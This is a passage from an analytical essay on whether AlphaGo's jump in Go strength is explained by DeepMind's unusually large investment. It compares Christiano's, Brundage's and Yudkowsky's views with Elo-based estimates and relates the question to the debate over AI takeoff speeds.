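3. A company that spends far more than earlier developers should therefore beat a trend set by small teams, and an extrapolation of that trend will forecast too little.

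In a chat with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that it was possible to make a lot of progress in Go because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". In an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky (2021), he said he would measure progress in Go by plotting Elo against time or research spending. He said that predicting AlphaGo Zero would require knowing how strength depends on spending as a project grows from a single programmer to a large team, and he thought most reasonable assumptions about this would give roughly the right answer.

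Brundage proposes keeping separate records for the best performance by a small team with little hardware and the best by a large team with a lot of hardware. By that standard, comparing AlphaGo's cluster with Crazy Stone means comparing the best of one category with the best of another. According to an online comment from 2025, incentives mattered in a similar way. If there had been good money in strong Go programs, developers would have built them earlier, and programs would have taken longer to go from useful sparring partners to far above any human.

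Grace's list supports the claim that Go had received little investment. The 2025 version of the claim needs a qualification, because the Ing Foundation's prize was a large incentive in the 1990s and drew only programs of about 6 kyu. Brundage himself thinks that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program on the hardware of ten or twenty years earlier. More money might have brought strong programs forward by a few years, to around 2013 or 2014, when GPUs had made large networks practical, but it could hardly have produced them in 1997.

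He adds that if the project had started ten or twenty years later, the extra hardware might have taken the same method from amateur to superhuman level in one jump. The size of a jump would then depend on how long a field goes without serious investment while hardware keeps improving. This fits Go reasonably well, since GPUs and neural networks improved a lot in the last few years before AlphaGo while Go programs barely advanced.

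Predicting the size of the gain is the hardest step to defend. We can test Christiano's remark with the rate of about 100 Elo points a year that better methods contributed before DeepMind arrived. Suppose a project has ten times the staff:

| Assumption about extra staff | Predicted gain from methods, per year |
|---|---|
| Progress is proportional to the size of the team | 1,000 |
| Progress grows with the square root of the team's size | about 320 |
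| Only the size of the whole field matters, and it doubles | 200 |

These assumptions all seem reasonable, but their predictions differ by a factor of five. Between December 2014 and October 2015, DeepMind's programs gained about 1,840 points, about 250 of them from the cluster. The rest is a gain of about 1,900 points a year, nearly double the highest prediction. Part of that gain only brought the program up to the level Zen and Crazy Stone had already reached, and games between versions of AlphaGo inflated the ratings, so the proportional assumption may be roughly right. But nobody in 2014 had a good reason to choose it over the other two.

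Christiano acknowledged some of this, saying that he didn't know in much detail what had happened with neural networks in board games and that his view of Go was "more like a prediction" than an account of the past.

### Objections to the argument

AI Impacts' formula doesn't include spending. AlphaGo might fall on a smooth curve if program strength were plotted against spending, but the public ratings would still show a jump over time. The graph against time is the relevant one for someone forecasting when programs would beat professionals, unless they also knew that DeepMind was about to spend more.

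A sharp increase in effort could mislead a forecaster who uses Grace's method. She assumes that effort stays roughly stable over a few years, so a jump in performance probably has some other cause. This was reasonable for the programs of 2013, but DeepMind's project made it false within two years, and a reader could not have predicted that from her data.

A more serious problem, which Brundage concedes, is the lack of any effort-adjusted trend from before AlphaGo. Without one, almost any result can be attributed to a large effort, and that explanation would have fit equally well if AlphaGo had been 500 points stronger or weaker. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether Go would have shown a discontinuity if there had been an economic incentive to play it well, and suggests that an experiment could in theory find out. It compares this with a proposal to give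 researchers modern hardware but only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks. Nobody seems to have run such a test for Go.

Facebook also had plenty of money and wasn't the first to reach professional strength, but its wealth is a poor measure of what it spent on Go, since Brundage counts only one or two people on its program. Its first attempt is evidence that hardware alone wasn't enough. Darkforest's search ran on up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, and was still several hundred points weaker. Two years later, Facebook used 2,000 GPUs and DeepMind's published method, and matched the professionals. Both the budget and the available knowledge had changed between the two attempts, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

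It also matters what developers spend the money on. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, objects that conventional tree search had stagnated, and that programs relying on it alone still couldn't approach the human champions in 2021. Crazy Stone would have gained at most about 520 points on AlphaGo's CPUs, so buying more hardware for the old method would not have been enough to beat Lee Sedol. The investment argument therefore has to include spending on research into a new method, which has much less predictable returns than spending on faster processors.

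After AlphaGo's success, the economist Robin Hanson accepted on Overcoming Bias that the gains small, secretive teams make can vary widely relative to their effort, but he argued that large gains are rare and that most improvement comes from many small steps. If he is right, AlphaGo may have been partly a lucky return on a large investment. That would be compatible with both Brundage's and Christiano's views.

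In a November 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed to a case that he thought low investment could not explain: EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games from far less play than its predecessors needed. He said that the reported results, if true, contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the problem. This is a fair kind of test, but one example from a different set of games can't settle how much of AlphaGo's lead came from spending.

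### Innovation and industry

The dispute over Go was part of a larger one about whether AI will improve gradually or in sudden jumps. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects far fewer surprises like AlphaGo once AI attracts trillions of dollars.

In the chat among Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky suggested that the underlying disagreement was whether advanced AI would resemble an innovation or a measure of performance across a whole industry. Christiano agreed. He argued that innovations rarely have large effects at first, and that by the time they matter a lot, many people are working on them and progress has become more regular. In his view, large jumps happen mostly where few people have tried. On this view, Go before 2014 was a field of innovation in which one company could outspend everyone else with a tiny part of its budget, which no company could do in the semiconductor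 industry.

Yudkowsky answered that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He gave the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb as inventions that don't fit the pattern. He noted in his exchange with Christiano that the Wrights had built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He also suspected that even the bomb could look like business as usual if one plotted destruction against the whole arms industry's spending instead of counting destruction per bomb.

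Christiano replied that the Wrights' machine had to become much better before it was important, which is why so few people were working on it. He granted that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought the bomb would have been a significant improvement in destruction per dollar after a few more years and tens of billions more, though not an absurdly large one.

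Go resembles the Wrights' case more than the bomb's, since few people had a financial reason to care how well computers played it. That makes AlphaGo weaker evidence about heavily funded fields, for either side. Christiano can explain the jump by the lack of earlier investment, but for the same reason Go can't confirm his claim that heavily funded fields improve smoothly. Progress slowed after Facebook, Tencent and others joined in, as he would expect, but it might also have slowed because the new method had already produced its largest improvements.
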